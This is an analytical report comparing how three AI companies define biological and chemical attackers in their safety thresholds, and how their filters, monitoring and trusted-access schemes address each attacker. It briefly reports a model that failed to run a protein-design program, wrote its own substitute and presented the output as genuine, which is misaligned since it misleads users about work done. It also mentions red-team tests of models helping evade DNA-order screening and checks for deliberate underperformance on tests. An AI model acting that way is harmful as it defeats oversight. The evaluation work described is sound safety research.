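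OpenAI expected to revisit these projections. It said they could change if hostility between states grew, if very capable models became available to the public, or if there were changes in the number and regulation of cloud laboratories and contract research organisations, which carry out laboratory work for paying customers. An attacker who can hire out part of the work needs less skill, so growth in these services could give some people who would otherwise fail a chance of succeeding.

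### What the profiles mean for users

OpenAI's framework allows three main arguments that a model is safe from malicious users: that they can't get dangerous help from it, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, and that the people with access won't misuse it. OpenAI used all three in its plans for ChatGPT agent, and each works better against some attackers than others.

For the first, the company sorted biological content into three categories. The model's training and the automated filters both follow them.

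| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users | Approved users under trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help linked to real weapons work, with hardly any legitimate use | Refused | Still blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Meaningful practical help with a self-replicating biological agent, which might serve a vaccine project or a weapon | No detailed, actionable help | Detailed answers |
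| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews that would not directly enable laboratory work | Answered | Answered |

The categories apply to the content of an answer, whoever asked for it. This suits Pathway 1 well, because a novice who gets only the overview cannot proceed without the detail. In June, OpenAI had said it wanted its models to offer "high-level insights that support expert understanding" and to withhold enough detail to prevent misuse by novices.

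The same design is weaker against Pathway 2. An expert can often supply the missing detail from training and experience, and may need only a good overview. OpenAI's June wording treats experts as legitimate users, but in Pathway 2 some of them are attackers. The refusal of all weaponization requests and the limit on detailed help still hinder experts. But OpenAI did not say which safeguards were meant specifically for experts, or how it had concluded that they were enough.

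OpenAI still claimed that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", and those pathways include experts. Later in the document, it accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It cited its quiz for novices to support its view that users could not get far by collecting harmless-looking pieces of information, but that quiz is weak evidence about a virologist who needs only two or three of the pieces.

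The line between high and low risk is also hard to draw in practice. OpenAI tested its slower filter, the reasoning model, on a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. The filter caught about 84% of the content it should have, and roughly a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had chosen to accept false alarms to miss less. These false alarms mostly affect biologists with ordinary questions, who belong to the same profession as the attackers in Pathway 2.

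The second argument is that OpenAI can catch people who seek dangerous answers. Automated systems scan conversations, and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, examine suspicious accounts and can ban their owners. OpenAI also tries to keep banned users from returning and to spot one person using several accounts. It may tell the police in extreme cases, which it did not define. OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its own testers, and its staff reviewed and banned every tester who had been active. That shows the process works on people who are trying hard to get dangerous answers, but someone who asks one careful question a week would be a harder test.

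Bans and police reports should deter a lone novice more than anyone else. A novice who depends on the model for months loses a lot if banned, and probably lives where the police can reach them. An expert who needs only occasional help loses less. A state can open new accounts under other names and doesn't have to worry about its own police.

The third argument concerns OpenAI's planned trusted access programme, which would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences the detailed dual-use answers it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI would review each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. This keeps out most novices, who have no laboratory or credible project, but it is a weaker test of intentions. Some approved customers will have the training that Pathway 2 describes, and the programme will give them better help than any ordinary user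 can get. OpenAI considered the remaining risk minimal because the access conditions were strict, but in July 2025 it was still building the programme, which had no track record.

OpenAI has since extended this approach to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access to the model for trusted developers who work on disease detection, screening and preparedness. In October 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, which lists trust-based access as a safeguard alongside the model's own behaviour and the filters.

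### What changed with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent and kept the same threat model. It described the two pathways and the three categories of content in the same words, and reused the filters without testing them again.

OpenAI did change how it trained GPT-5 to respond. Earlier models learned mainly to comply with allowed requests and refuse the rest. GPT-5 was trained to give "safe completions", in which the model tries to be as helpful as it can while keeping the answer itself safe. The old method worked poorly when users hid their intent, particularly in biology, where a general answer can be harmless but a detailed one dangerous. With the new method, the model doesn't have to judge whether the user is a student or a terrorist. That should help most against attackers who can make a request look innocent, which experts are better placed to do than novices.

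The other change came from offering GPT-5 to outside developers, because the attacker might be a developer or one of its customers. OpenAI created an optional label that lets a developer show which requests come from the same person. If OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests, it recommends that the developer use the label and may withdraw access if the developer declines. With the label, OpenAI can hold back answers to a suspicious end user until it has checked them, or ban only that person.

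Some of the measures are aimed at developers who misuse the models themselves. OpenAI looks for signs that a developer is trying to get around its safeguards, and may suspend the account. It can ask for payment or identity information before giving access. It screens the model's answers for biological and chemical danger even when a customer's contract forbids OpenAI to keep those answers.

These additions deal more with where an attacker might be than with who the attacker is. A novice could use someone else's app without the developer's knowledge, and a small company could be a front for a capable group. OpenAI did not add a new profile for either case, and it still feared that the model would help the same novices and experts as in July.

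### The later system cards

The safeguards for GPT-5.2 were largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

By September 2026 OpenAI's main concern had moved to cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens by reporting that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level in that field. OpenAI had also trained the model to be more cautious with users it had flagged as potentially high risk, and to refuse them a broader range of dual-use help. The rules for an ordinary user, which in 2025 had depended on the content of the answer, could now become stricter because of the user's record. A suspicious record could reveal more than any single request about the experts of Pathway 2, whose individual questions may look like normal science.

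OpenAI kept the biological designation for its November release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, at High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical threat modelling, and separates the tests for High biological capabilities from those for Critical ones.

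OpenAI treated its 2025 models as High without definitive evidence, so the High rating alone does not settle whether the designation is still precautionary. OpenAI was firmer about cybersecurity, saying that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold", which is a finding about the model rather than a precaution.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, describes a highly capable model with mixed results in biology relative to earlier ones, and no distinct step up. SecureBio was more concerned about the safeguards. It tested whether the model would help someone get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. OpenAI's 2025 categories put such requests under weaponization, and its models were supposed always to refuse them. With the separate filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. After SecureBio reported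 the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

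## Google DeepMind: the low-resourced actor

Google DeepMind defined its attacker by resources and didn't mention education. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) contains CBRN Uplift Level 1, the threshold that later applied to Deep Think. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", leading to "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that can be used for legitimate research or to make a weapon.

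A low-resourced actor could be an experienced chemist with no money or someone who left school at sixteen. The threshold doesn't define how little money, equipment or help counts as low, but it is more specific about the result. A model that explains a procedure perfectly has not reached the threshold if the reader is hardly any closer to killing large numbers of people. Google DeepMind said it had set its thresholds conservatively, and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

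### How the alert threshold works

Google DeepMind tests its most powerful models at intervals, and models can improve a great deal between rounds. It therefore places the alert threshold where a model might reach the capability threshold before the next round. If the safety buffer between the two thresholds is wide enough, a model below the alert threshold in one round should still be below the capability threshold in the next. Under the February framework, Google DeepMind can test more often or move the alert threshold if fast progress makes the buffer too small.

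When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the capability threshold and how much risk it poses, with outside experts if necessary. They write a response plan, which a governance body has to approve. Most plans are mainly extra safeguards. If the available safeguards might not be enough, the plan can include a pause in release or further development. If the model is still far from the capability threshold, the plan may only add more testing.

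Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Deep Think was compared with, had not reached the alert threshold for CBRN. Outside specialists who had regularly tested Google DeepMind's leading models concluded overall that the models could pull information together and suggest broad strategies, but often lacked the consistent, verified detail a low-resourced actor would need to carry them out.

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests on the model because it differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think reached the alert threshold with answers that were more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than those of earlier models, but the answers did not consistently get an attacker past all the important obstacles. It remained unclear whether help with some stages of some attacks substantially increased someone's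 ability to cause mass casualties.

In a single release, Gemini went from below the alert threshold to a level where Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the capability threshold. The buffer between the two thresholds is supposed to prevent this. Deep Think may have been an unusually large jump, or the tests may have been too imprecise to tell the two levels apart. The second explanation looks more likely, because Google DeepMind later decided that Deep Think had been below the capability threshold.

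### The attackers in the Deep Think model card

The model card refers to attackers in several ways. Only the first phrase in the table is part of the threshold.

| Wording | Where Google DeepMind uses it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "low-resourced actor" | The threshold, the threat modelling and the expert testing | Few resources; no stated level of skill |
| "relevant actors" | The summary of where the model gives significant uplift | Some attackers matter to the assessment and others don't, but the phrase doesn't say which |
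| "motivated threat actor" | A survey of experts about an attacker's chance of success | A real intention to attack |
| "malicious actors" | The explanation of the multiple-choice tests | Harmful intent; nothing about skill or resources |
| "types of actors" | The description of the open-ended questions | More than one kind of attacker |
| "threat actors" | The account of the safeguards | Anyone who tries to get dangerous help from the model |

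The word "motivated" leaves out a large part of the risk. Assuming that someone is determined to attack lets experts estimate how much a model improves that person's chances, but not how many such people exist. The phrase also omits the limit on resources, though the associated testing was based on what a low-resourced actor would need.

Google DeepMind varied the "types of actors" in its open-ended questions, along with their equipment and the harm they intended. Some questions were ones a non-expert might ask, while others required a PhD and many years of experience. The company therefore considered skill, even though its threshold doesn't mention it. It did not list the types of actors or say how much each one counted toward the result.

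In practice, Google DeepMind's low-resourced actor seems to lack expertise as well as resources. The outside testers of Deep Think counted it as a limitation that the model's answers sometimes contained mistakes only an expert would notice. That makes sense if the attacker is a layperson, who would follow the bad advice, but a trained biologist with little money might correct it. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that making such weapons takes specialised knowledge and skills as well as restricted tools and materials.

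The company was also not entirely consistent about what the attacker has to achieve. Its explanation of the safeguards described the threshold as help to "develop and deploy a CBRN weapon", although the formal definition refers only to help with scientific protocols. If laboratory work was what had been holding the attacker back, a model that was very useful in the laboratory and no use afterward could meet the formal definition, but it would be harder to fit under the description in the explanation.

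### How the attacker's bottlenecks shaped the safeguards

Google DeepMind's own specialists and outside partners worked out the routes a low-resourced actor might take to try to cause a mass casualty event. For each route, they looked for bottlenecks, the steps that are both highly complex and crucial to the attack. They then assessed whether AI could get the attacker past them.

OpenAI similarly searched for critical steps, but it wanted steps shared by several types of attacker, while Google DeepMind looked for the steps where one type gets stuck. Google DeepMind's method should produce a list that fits the threshold closely. The list may fit other attackers badly, because a well-equipped organisation could get through some of these steps without help and struggle with later ones that a low-resourced actor would never reach.

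Some bottlenecks are also beyond a chatbot's control, since it can't supply restricted materials. This makes an attack less likely to succeed, and it means the safeguards only have to address obstacles that information can remove. Google DeepMind therefore aimed to block answers it believed would materially assist an attack, while interfering as little as possible with harmless ones.

Besides blocking, the company limits how much each person can use the model. It expected that developing a weapon would take many exchanges over a long period, so it thought these limits would slow attackers down and give its monitoring more chances to notice them. An automated system reviews past usage for possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, read the conversations it flags. These checks can be slower and more thorough than those that run during a conversation because no user is waiting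 for an answer. Staff also use them to discover new kinds of misuse and improve the faster filters. Testers keep trying to defeat the safeguards, both with universal jailbreaks and with ones that work only on a particular question.

Google DeepMind concluded that these measures were enough based on an internal safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Under the February framework, a governance body must accept the safety case for a model that has reached a capability threshold before the model can go on general release. Google DeepMind prepared one for Deep Think as if the model had reached the threshold, though it had not established this. The safety case drew on the safeguards and on the results of the attempts to defeat them.

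The company said the safety case addresses "the risks we have identified". This is a sensible limit, since nobody can assess dangers they haven't thought of. But if the specialists overlooked a route that a low-resourced actor could take when they modelled the threats, the safety case would not cover it.

Outsiders can't check for such gaps. Google DeepMind withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. The model card omits the list of bottlenecks, the safety case, and the scenarios in which Deep Think gave the most help. Most of this would be unwise to publish, but Google DeepMind could probably have safely said roughly what budget or equipment a low-resourced actor has, which would have made the finding much easier to interpret.

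The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, had compared the companies' reporting of CBRN tests the month before. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google DeepMind's reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro as having a "moderate level of detail" and Anthropic's reporting for Claude Opus 4 as high. The ratings cover how much each company disclosed about its tests, so they don't show which model was more dangerous.

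### Why define an attacker by resources?

A good argument for Google DeepMind's approach is that a degree is a poor guide to what someone can do. Making a weapon takes knowledge, but also a workspace, equipment, materials and perhaps colleagues. A government can hire specialists, so a model may only save it some time and money. Someone who could never afford a specialist gains much more from having something like one at any hour. On this view, the help an attacker could get without the model is what matters, and expertise is one of several resources the attacker may lack.

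Defining attackers by their resources also works better for groups. A group's money, equipment and space can be added up, but its members may differ in education, so a group of ten with one biology graduate is hard to place under a definition based on academic background. A definition based on resources can also include a trained scientist who acts alone without an institution's laboratory, whom OpenAI's novice threshold leaves out.

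Tying the threshold to mass casualties also helps by focusing attention on whether the model's help would change the outcome, which an answer may not do even if it looks alarming. The threshold can cover an attacker who needs help with only one step, as long as that step is what prevents the attack.

Another part of the company's framework gives this reasoning some support. One of its thresholds for cyber attacks measures uplift by whether a model cuts the cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more. In 2026, when explaining its security standard, Google DeepMind also wrote that attackers with low to medium resources would probably get the most CBRN uplift.

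The main weakness of such a threshold is that it is hard to test. A company can recruit people without biology training and measure how much a model helps them. To test a low-resourced actor, it first has to decide what the person can afford. Experts then have to estimate whether the model's help could lead to a mass casualty event, because nobody can run that experiment. The definition probably describes the danger better than one based on education, but it is less concrete, and two careful people could easily apply it differently.

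### From "low" to "low to medium" resources

Google DeepMind revised the framework seven weeks after releasing Deep Think. The company explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. It said it would continue to apply safeguards before models reached the thresholds.

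In November, Google DeepMind named a different attacker. Under its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough, in a set of reference scenarios, to raise the expected amount of severe harm. Reference scenarios are the specific attacks the company uses for its assessment. It chose them using published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own specialists' judgement.

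The new wording adds attackers with medium resources, which on its own would make the threshold easier to reach. The second half changes what the model's help must lead to by introducing expected harm, which combines how bad an attack would be with how likely it is. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people and a model raises the chance of it happening in a given year from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is one death a year, even though the model has doubled the chance of an attack. In August, the company had to consider how much more capable a model made an attacker, and now it also had to consider how much harm that would be expected to add.

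Google DeepMind said its estimates of harm were highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. It said it used them to get an idea of the scale of harm and to decide which scenarios deserved the most attention. A single doubtful assumption about how many people would attempt an attack could change the estimates a great deal.

In the November report, Google DeepMind also said that its later analysis of Deep Think had "confirmed that the CCL [critical capability level] was not met". The company had added the safeguards in August as a precaution, before it knew whether the model had reached that level. It is unclear from the statement whether the company used the old definition or the new one for this analysis.

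Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the capability threshold either, or even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. It did better than earlier models on a set of questions about laboratory biology, with a notable gain over Deep Think in one part, and about the same on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. These results are not evidence that the newer model knew less about dangerous subjects. Google DeepMind said the revised framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", so at least some of the difference between the two models' threshold results probably comes from the change in how the company judged them. The company kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

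The company's outside testers found that, in their chemical and biological scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. Two attackers with the same small budget could therefore get very different amounts of help. The finding covers only one model, which the company judged to be below its threshold, and a better model might help both groups equally. Still, it suggests that anyone applying a threshold based on resources needs to consider the attacker's skill too, as Google DeepMind's testers seem to have done.

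### The tracked level and the 2026 models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) kept the November wording and added a lower level for the same attackers. A model reaches this "tracked capability level" if it gives low to medium resourced actors enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The glossary gives no number of deaths for "significant" or "severe".

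The tracked level partly fills a gap left by the focus on mass casualties, under which an attack that killed a few dozen people might not have counted as severe. Models at both levels need an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but only those at the higher level also need a safety case. In the same update, the company raised the security it recommends for the higher level.

Google DeepMind also changed its description of the alert threshold, which now sits "marginally earlier" than the capability threshold. If a model reaches the alert threshold but turns out to be far from the capability threshold, the response plan may now include updating the alert threshold. In February 2025, the suggested response was additional testing. It is reasonable to raise the alert threshold if it triggered too early, as may plausibly have happened with Deep Think. But if the company raises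 it each time a model reaches it, the warning will come later and later.

Google DeepMind gave the April changes little publicity. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that this was the only version of the framework published without a press release. The company did add a short note to its September 2025 post, saying the tracked levels would help it notice "potential less extreme risks sooner".

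In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN. It also considered whether the model could tell that it was being tested and deliberately did worse, since a low score is reassuring only if the model did its best. Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as the company's strongest model and highlights its abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks.

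## Which novices, experts, groups and states each account covers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe attackers by different properties. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold depends on education, OpenAI's High threshold on expertise, and Google DeepMind's CBRN Uplift Level 1 on resources. These properties often go together, but not always. For example, a laboratory technician with twenty years' experience may have no degree, and a software millionaire may have no laboratory experience.

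The companies differ most about money. In an appendix to its May 2025 policy, Anthropic assumes that attackers have money and up to a year to spend on the project but start without specialist knowledge. It uses these assumptions when it compares a model with the online resources of 2023. Google DeepMind assumes an attacker with few resources and doesn't specify their expertise. OpenAI's definition of a novice doesn't mention money or time.

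A model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's. If its advice were useful only to people who could pay for a laboratory, it might meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. If it helped a biologist with no money but nobody without biology training, it might meet Google DeepMind's but not Anthropic's. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that its comparison is hard to make in practice, and said the note was meant to clarify what the threshold means.

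People with some training in biology are hard to classify. For one of its knowledge tests, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 with three groups: novices with STEM degrees, "intermediates" with degrees in the field, and experts with PhDs in the field. CBRN-3 covers the novices and excludes the experts. A biology graduate with a year or two of laboratory work has a basic STEM background but also some specialised expertise, so the policy could be read as including or excluding them. OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background" fits this person better, unless their experience is more than basic.

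### Four attackers and three definitions

Suppose four attackers want to make the same known biological weapon. The first is an engineering graduate who works alone and has little money. The second is a rich group that can buy equipment and rent premises, and includes several engineering or computing graduates but no biologists. The third is a virologist with a doctorate who works alone, without backers. The fourth is a state programme with a government budget and a team of experienced biologists.

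The table shows which attackers each threshold covered in the summer of 2025. An attacker is marked "inside" if a model would reach the threshold by giving that attacker enough help. An attacker marked "outside" may be very dangerous, but a model that helped only that attacker would stay below the threshold.

| Attacker | Anthropic (CBRN-3) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind (CBRN Uplift Level 1) |
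|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering graduate with little money | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Rich group without biologists | Inside | Inside | Unclear |
| Trained virologist working alone | Outside | Outside, but named in Pathway 2 | Unclear |
| State programme with an expert team | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The engineering graduate is the only case that all three accounts cover, and even this row involves some judgement. Engineering is a "relevant" background in OpenAI's wording only if "relevant" is meant broadly, as it probably is. Anthropic's wording clearly covers this person, but Anthropic also assumes that the attacker has funding, which doesn't fit. A model might help an engineer who can afford a laboratory a lot but help one who can't very little, in which case Anthropic's assessment could overstate the help a poor engineer would get.

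The rich group fits Anthropic's description best, because it has money and technical degrees but no specialists. OpenAI's threshold also covers it if "relevant" is again read broadly. Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to apply. The group has plenty of money and equipment, so it isn't low-resourced in the ordinary sense. But if expertise counts as a resource, the group is short of the one it most needs. Google DeepMind didn't say whether a surplus of one resource makes up for a lack of another. Its later wording, "low to medium resourced actors", doesn't make clear whether the group is covered, since a rich group may be neither.

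Hiring a biologist would make this group more dangerous, yet neither CBRN-3 nor OpenAI's High threshold would then clearly cover it.

The virologist has an undergraduate science degree, like the engineer, but Anthropic excludes this person by assuming no specialised expertise. OpenAI's threshold also excludes the virologist because it refers to novices, but OpenAI was the only one of the three companies to explicitly include such a person in its threat model, among the experts in Pathway 2. Whether Google DeepMind's account covers the virologist depends on the person's resources. A virologist who has lost access to a laboratory and lives on savings is low-resourced by any ordinary standard, while one who works in a well-equipped laboratory can use the employer's resources. Google DeepMind's testers, however, seem to have had a less skilled person in mind.

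The state programme is outside all three thresholds because it has both expertise and resources. Its exclusion from Google DeepMind's threshold became less clear in the autumn of 2025, when the company extended that threshold to medium resources. At the time, Anthropic described the state programmes in its higher threshold as "moderately resourced". If the two companies meant similar budgets, some of those programmes could fall within Google DeepMind's new wording, though Google DeepMind probably didn't intend this.

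### The higher thresholds in 2025

Two of the companies had a higher threshold for more capable attackers. Anthropic added its version, CBRN-4, on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially increase the ability of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" to develop CBRN weapons. It might do this by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or removing technical barriers.

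Anthropic made this more concrete with a working definition, under which a model would have to enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The team doesn't need to belong to a state. A rich private group that had recruited several new PhDs would have the right skills, although the main wording refers only to state programmes. Anthropic dropped the reference to states in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company called a further rewording that year a clarification, not a substantive change.

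Anthropic's policy required it to check that Claude Opus 4 did not need the protections for CBRN-4, which the company had not yet specified. Anthropic used three main kinds of evidence:

- SecureBio wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error.
- The AI company Faculty.ai helped to develop six computational tasks on analysing and designing pathogens. On four of them, every model tested was clearly below the level at which Anthropic would have become concerned.
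- A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days trying to get help with designing new weapons. Claude Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place, but it was about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without refusals.

Anthropic concluded that the model was "still far from" the higher threshold. Much of this argument depends on the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic considered far below CBRN-4. Both models scored much higher on SecureBio's questions than the 10% or so that its researchers expected from human experts, so Anthropic couldn't treat the result as reassuring in itself. It counted the lack of improvement as weak evidence and warned that gradual gains can hide when a model crosses a threshold. The computational tasks are better evidence, but their scores were hard to interpret because the models could sometimes find an answer in the literature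 instead of working it out.

The evidence on CBRN-4 also covers the invention of new weapons better than faster work on known ones. Anthropic's specialist was asked about new weapons, and the questions on creative biology were a rough proxy for the ability to invent them. But a state programme could also gain a great deal from a model that only saved its scientists months of work on a known weapon. Only the computational tasks addressed this kind of acceleration, and they did not cover laboratory work. Anthropic described its work on this threat model as preliminary.

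A model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the most serious category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI thought that spreading the ability to create such a new threat could cause millions of deaths. At the High level, it was concerned with more frequent attacks using known weapons.

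The attacker in the first case is an expert. OpenAI doesn't mention the attacker's skill in the second case, where the model and its equipment would do the work. Someone with no training could then be as dangerous as a virologist with access to the same system, so expertise would matter much less than who controlled the equipment.

OpenAI brought in biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, to check ChatGPT agent against the Critical level. The experts designed scenarios and tried to get a version without safeguards to help with new threats. They rated none of the sessions as Critical. The model was good at drawing together published work, but the experts found no significant uplift over existing resources in designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous.

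OpenAI didn't report a separate test of whether the model could complete the process without people. Other results make it look very unlikely that it could have done so in July 2025, because it was too unreliable at computer tasks to run a laboratory. In one exercise, SecureBio asked the model to use a specialised program for designing proteins. The model failed to install or run the program, wrote its own substitute, and presented the output as though it had come from the real one. Seven outside specialists also found the model weaker at carrying out tasks than at answering questions.

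A Critical finding would have been far more disruptive for OpenAI than a High one. The company had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its policy was to halt further development until it had. Anthropic was in a similar position with CBRN-4, though its policy stated the consequence less bluntly. Both companies therefore had a strong interest in finding that their models fell below these thresholds. Nothing in the published results suggests that they were wrong, but that interest is a good reason to involve outside experts, as both companies did.

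Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contains two levels for AI research and two for models that might undermine human control, but only one for CBRN weapons. The company therefore had no higher CBRN level, with an expert or state attacker, to test Deep Think against, and made no finding that the model fell short of one. It was still undecided about whether Deep Think had reached the one level it had. The company did consider stronger attackers in its reasoning about cyber attacks, which refers to "fairly well-resourced threat actors".

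A single level can be enough if models gain abilities in the expected order. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds at the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm. A model that could transform a state programme would presumably have become useful to a low-resourced actor much earlier, so its safeguards would already be in place. But a model might instead become very good at design work that only specialists can use, while still giving poor guidance to anyone else. The framework also specified no stronger protections for a model that went well beyond the first level.

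Neither of Anthropic's two thresholds covers a virologist working alone, who has too much expertise for CBRN-3 and is not a state programme. OpenAI's thresholds leave out an expert who wants a known weapon, but Pathway 2 covers that case. Neither of the other companies published an equivalent of Pathway 2 in 2025.

### Why the safeguards also affect other attackers

The labels mostly determine when a company has to add safeguards, and the filters then apply to every user. To build its filters, Anthropic sorted uses of Claude into prohibited uses, uses that may be acceptable but are relevant to its threat models, and clearly acceptable uses. It then generated examples of each and trained the filters on them. Because these categories depend on the request and the answer, a government scientist who asked for prohibited help would be subject to the same filter as an engineering graduate.

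OpenAI likewise applied its filters to all ChatGPT agent traffic. An expert might phrase a request more carefully, but the filters also check the model's answer before the user sees it, so they can catch a dangerous answer to a professional-sounding question.

Some of the withheld material may matter more to people with training. In June 2025, OpenAI said it would be cautious about giving detailed instructions and troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Only people who are already running an experiment need help troubleshooting it, and a virologist is more likely to get that far than an engineer, so a safeguard designed for novices can also hinder experts.

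The case for these safeguards is weaker when the attacker is an expert who needs less help, or a different kind of help. Anthropic's filters blocked only a narrow range of information, chosen with CBRN-3 attackers in mind. A state programme might most need help with a stage of the work that a novice would never reach. A lone virologist might also be exempted from the filters as a vetted customer.

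The attacker label therefore affects whether the stricter filters are required, even if the filters themselves don't use it. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies, a model that greatly helped virologists but barely helped engineers would not have required them.

### Two past attackers

People outside governments have carried out very few serious biological attacks, so past cases are only a limited guide. Two of the best-known cases involved quite different attackers, and neither closely matches the 2025 thresholds.

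Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement with thousands of followers and a lot of money. It recruited science graduates, and the leader of its biological work had been a postgraduate student in the life sciences. The group spent years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons, but its attempts to use them are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical weapons were more effective. In March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

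Aum had too much money to be an obvious low-resourced actor and too much scientific training to be a clear case of novices, and it was not a state. It most resembles the rich group in the table, if that group hired a few scientists.

Aum's failure with biological weapons supports two different conclusions. The group had money, time and some relevant education, so it must have lacked something else. If it lacked knowledge that a good adviser could have supplied, a capable model might have changed the outcome, and Anthropic is right to worry about funded people without specialised expertise. But a large organisation with trained members failed after years of effort, which suggests that an engineer with a chatbot is very unlikely to succeed. Aum was also secretive and had an authoritarian leader, and a model would not have made its members better at admitting mistakes.

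In 2001, letters containing anthrax mailed to US media offices and two senators killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them, acting alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A US National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

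If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert insider with access to an excellent laboratory. CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High threshold would not cover him. Google DeepMind's threshold would probably exclude him too, if the laboratory counts among his resources. People often use the case to argue for prioritising experts, because one trained person apparently did what a wealthy organisation could not.

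But the attacker in 2001 had no AI model and, on the FBI's account, didn't need one, so a safeguard on a chatbot would have made no difference. AI companies have much more influence over the risk from people whom a model makes more likely to succeed, and those are not necessarily the people most likely to carry out an attack.

Both cases also suggest that the number of deaths may not depend on the attacker's skill. Aum's chemical attack killed more people than the letters did. Neither attack came close to the thousands of deaths or serious injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, except perhaps by the broadest count of those hurt in Tokyo. The companies are trying to prevent something worse than any non-state group has done with a biological weapon, so the record can't show who would do it.

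### Novices or experts first?

The best argument for starting with novices is that there are so many of them. Anthropic wrote that a CBRN-3 capability "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Many specialists in dangerous pathogens also work under security checks and alongside colleagues who would notice odd behaviour, while nobody watches most of the tens of millions of people with science and engineering degrees.

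Experts are much more likely to succeed on each attempt, because they can follow a model's advice and notice its mistakes, and they may already have a laboratory. Improving their ability could matter more than equally improving the ability of someone who would fail anyway.

The disagreement depends on how many people try an attack and how likely each is to succeed. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of successful attacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 million potential attackers are novices and 10,000 are experts, and that one in a million of each group tries in a given year. Novices would then make ten attempts a year and experts one every hundred years.

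| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success without a model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected successes a year without a model | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Added by a model that supplies much of a novice's missing skill | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Added by a model that supplies facts but little practical skill | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Without the model, the two groups pose equal risk. In both of the last two rows, the model doubles the expert's chance of success. If it also makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed, novices account for nine times as much of the added risk as experts. If it makes a novice only 10% more likely to succeed, experts account for ten times as much as novices. The number of novices is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how far the model can make up for their lack of practical skill.

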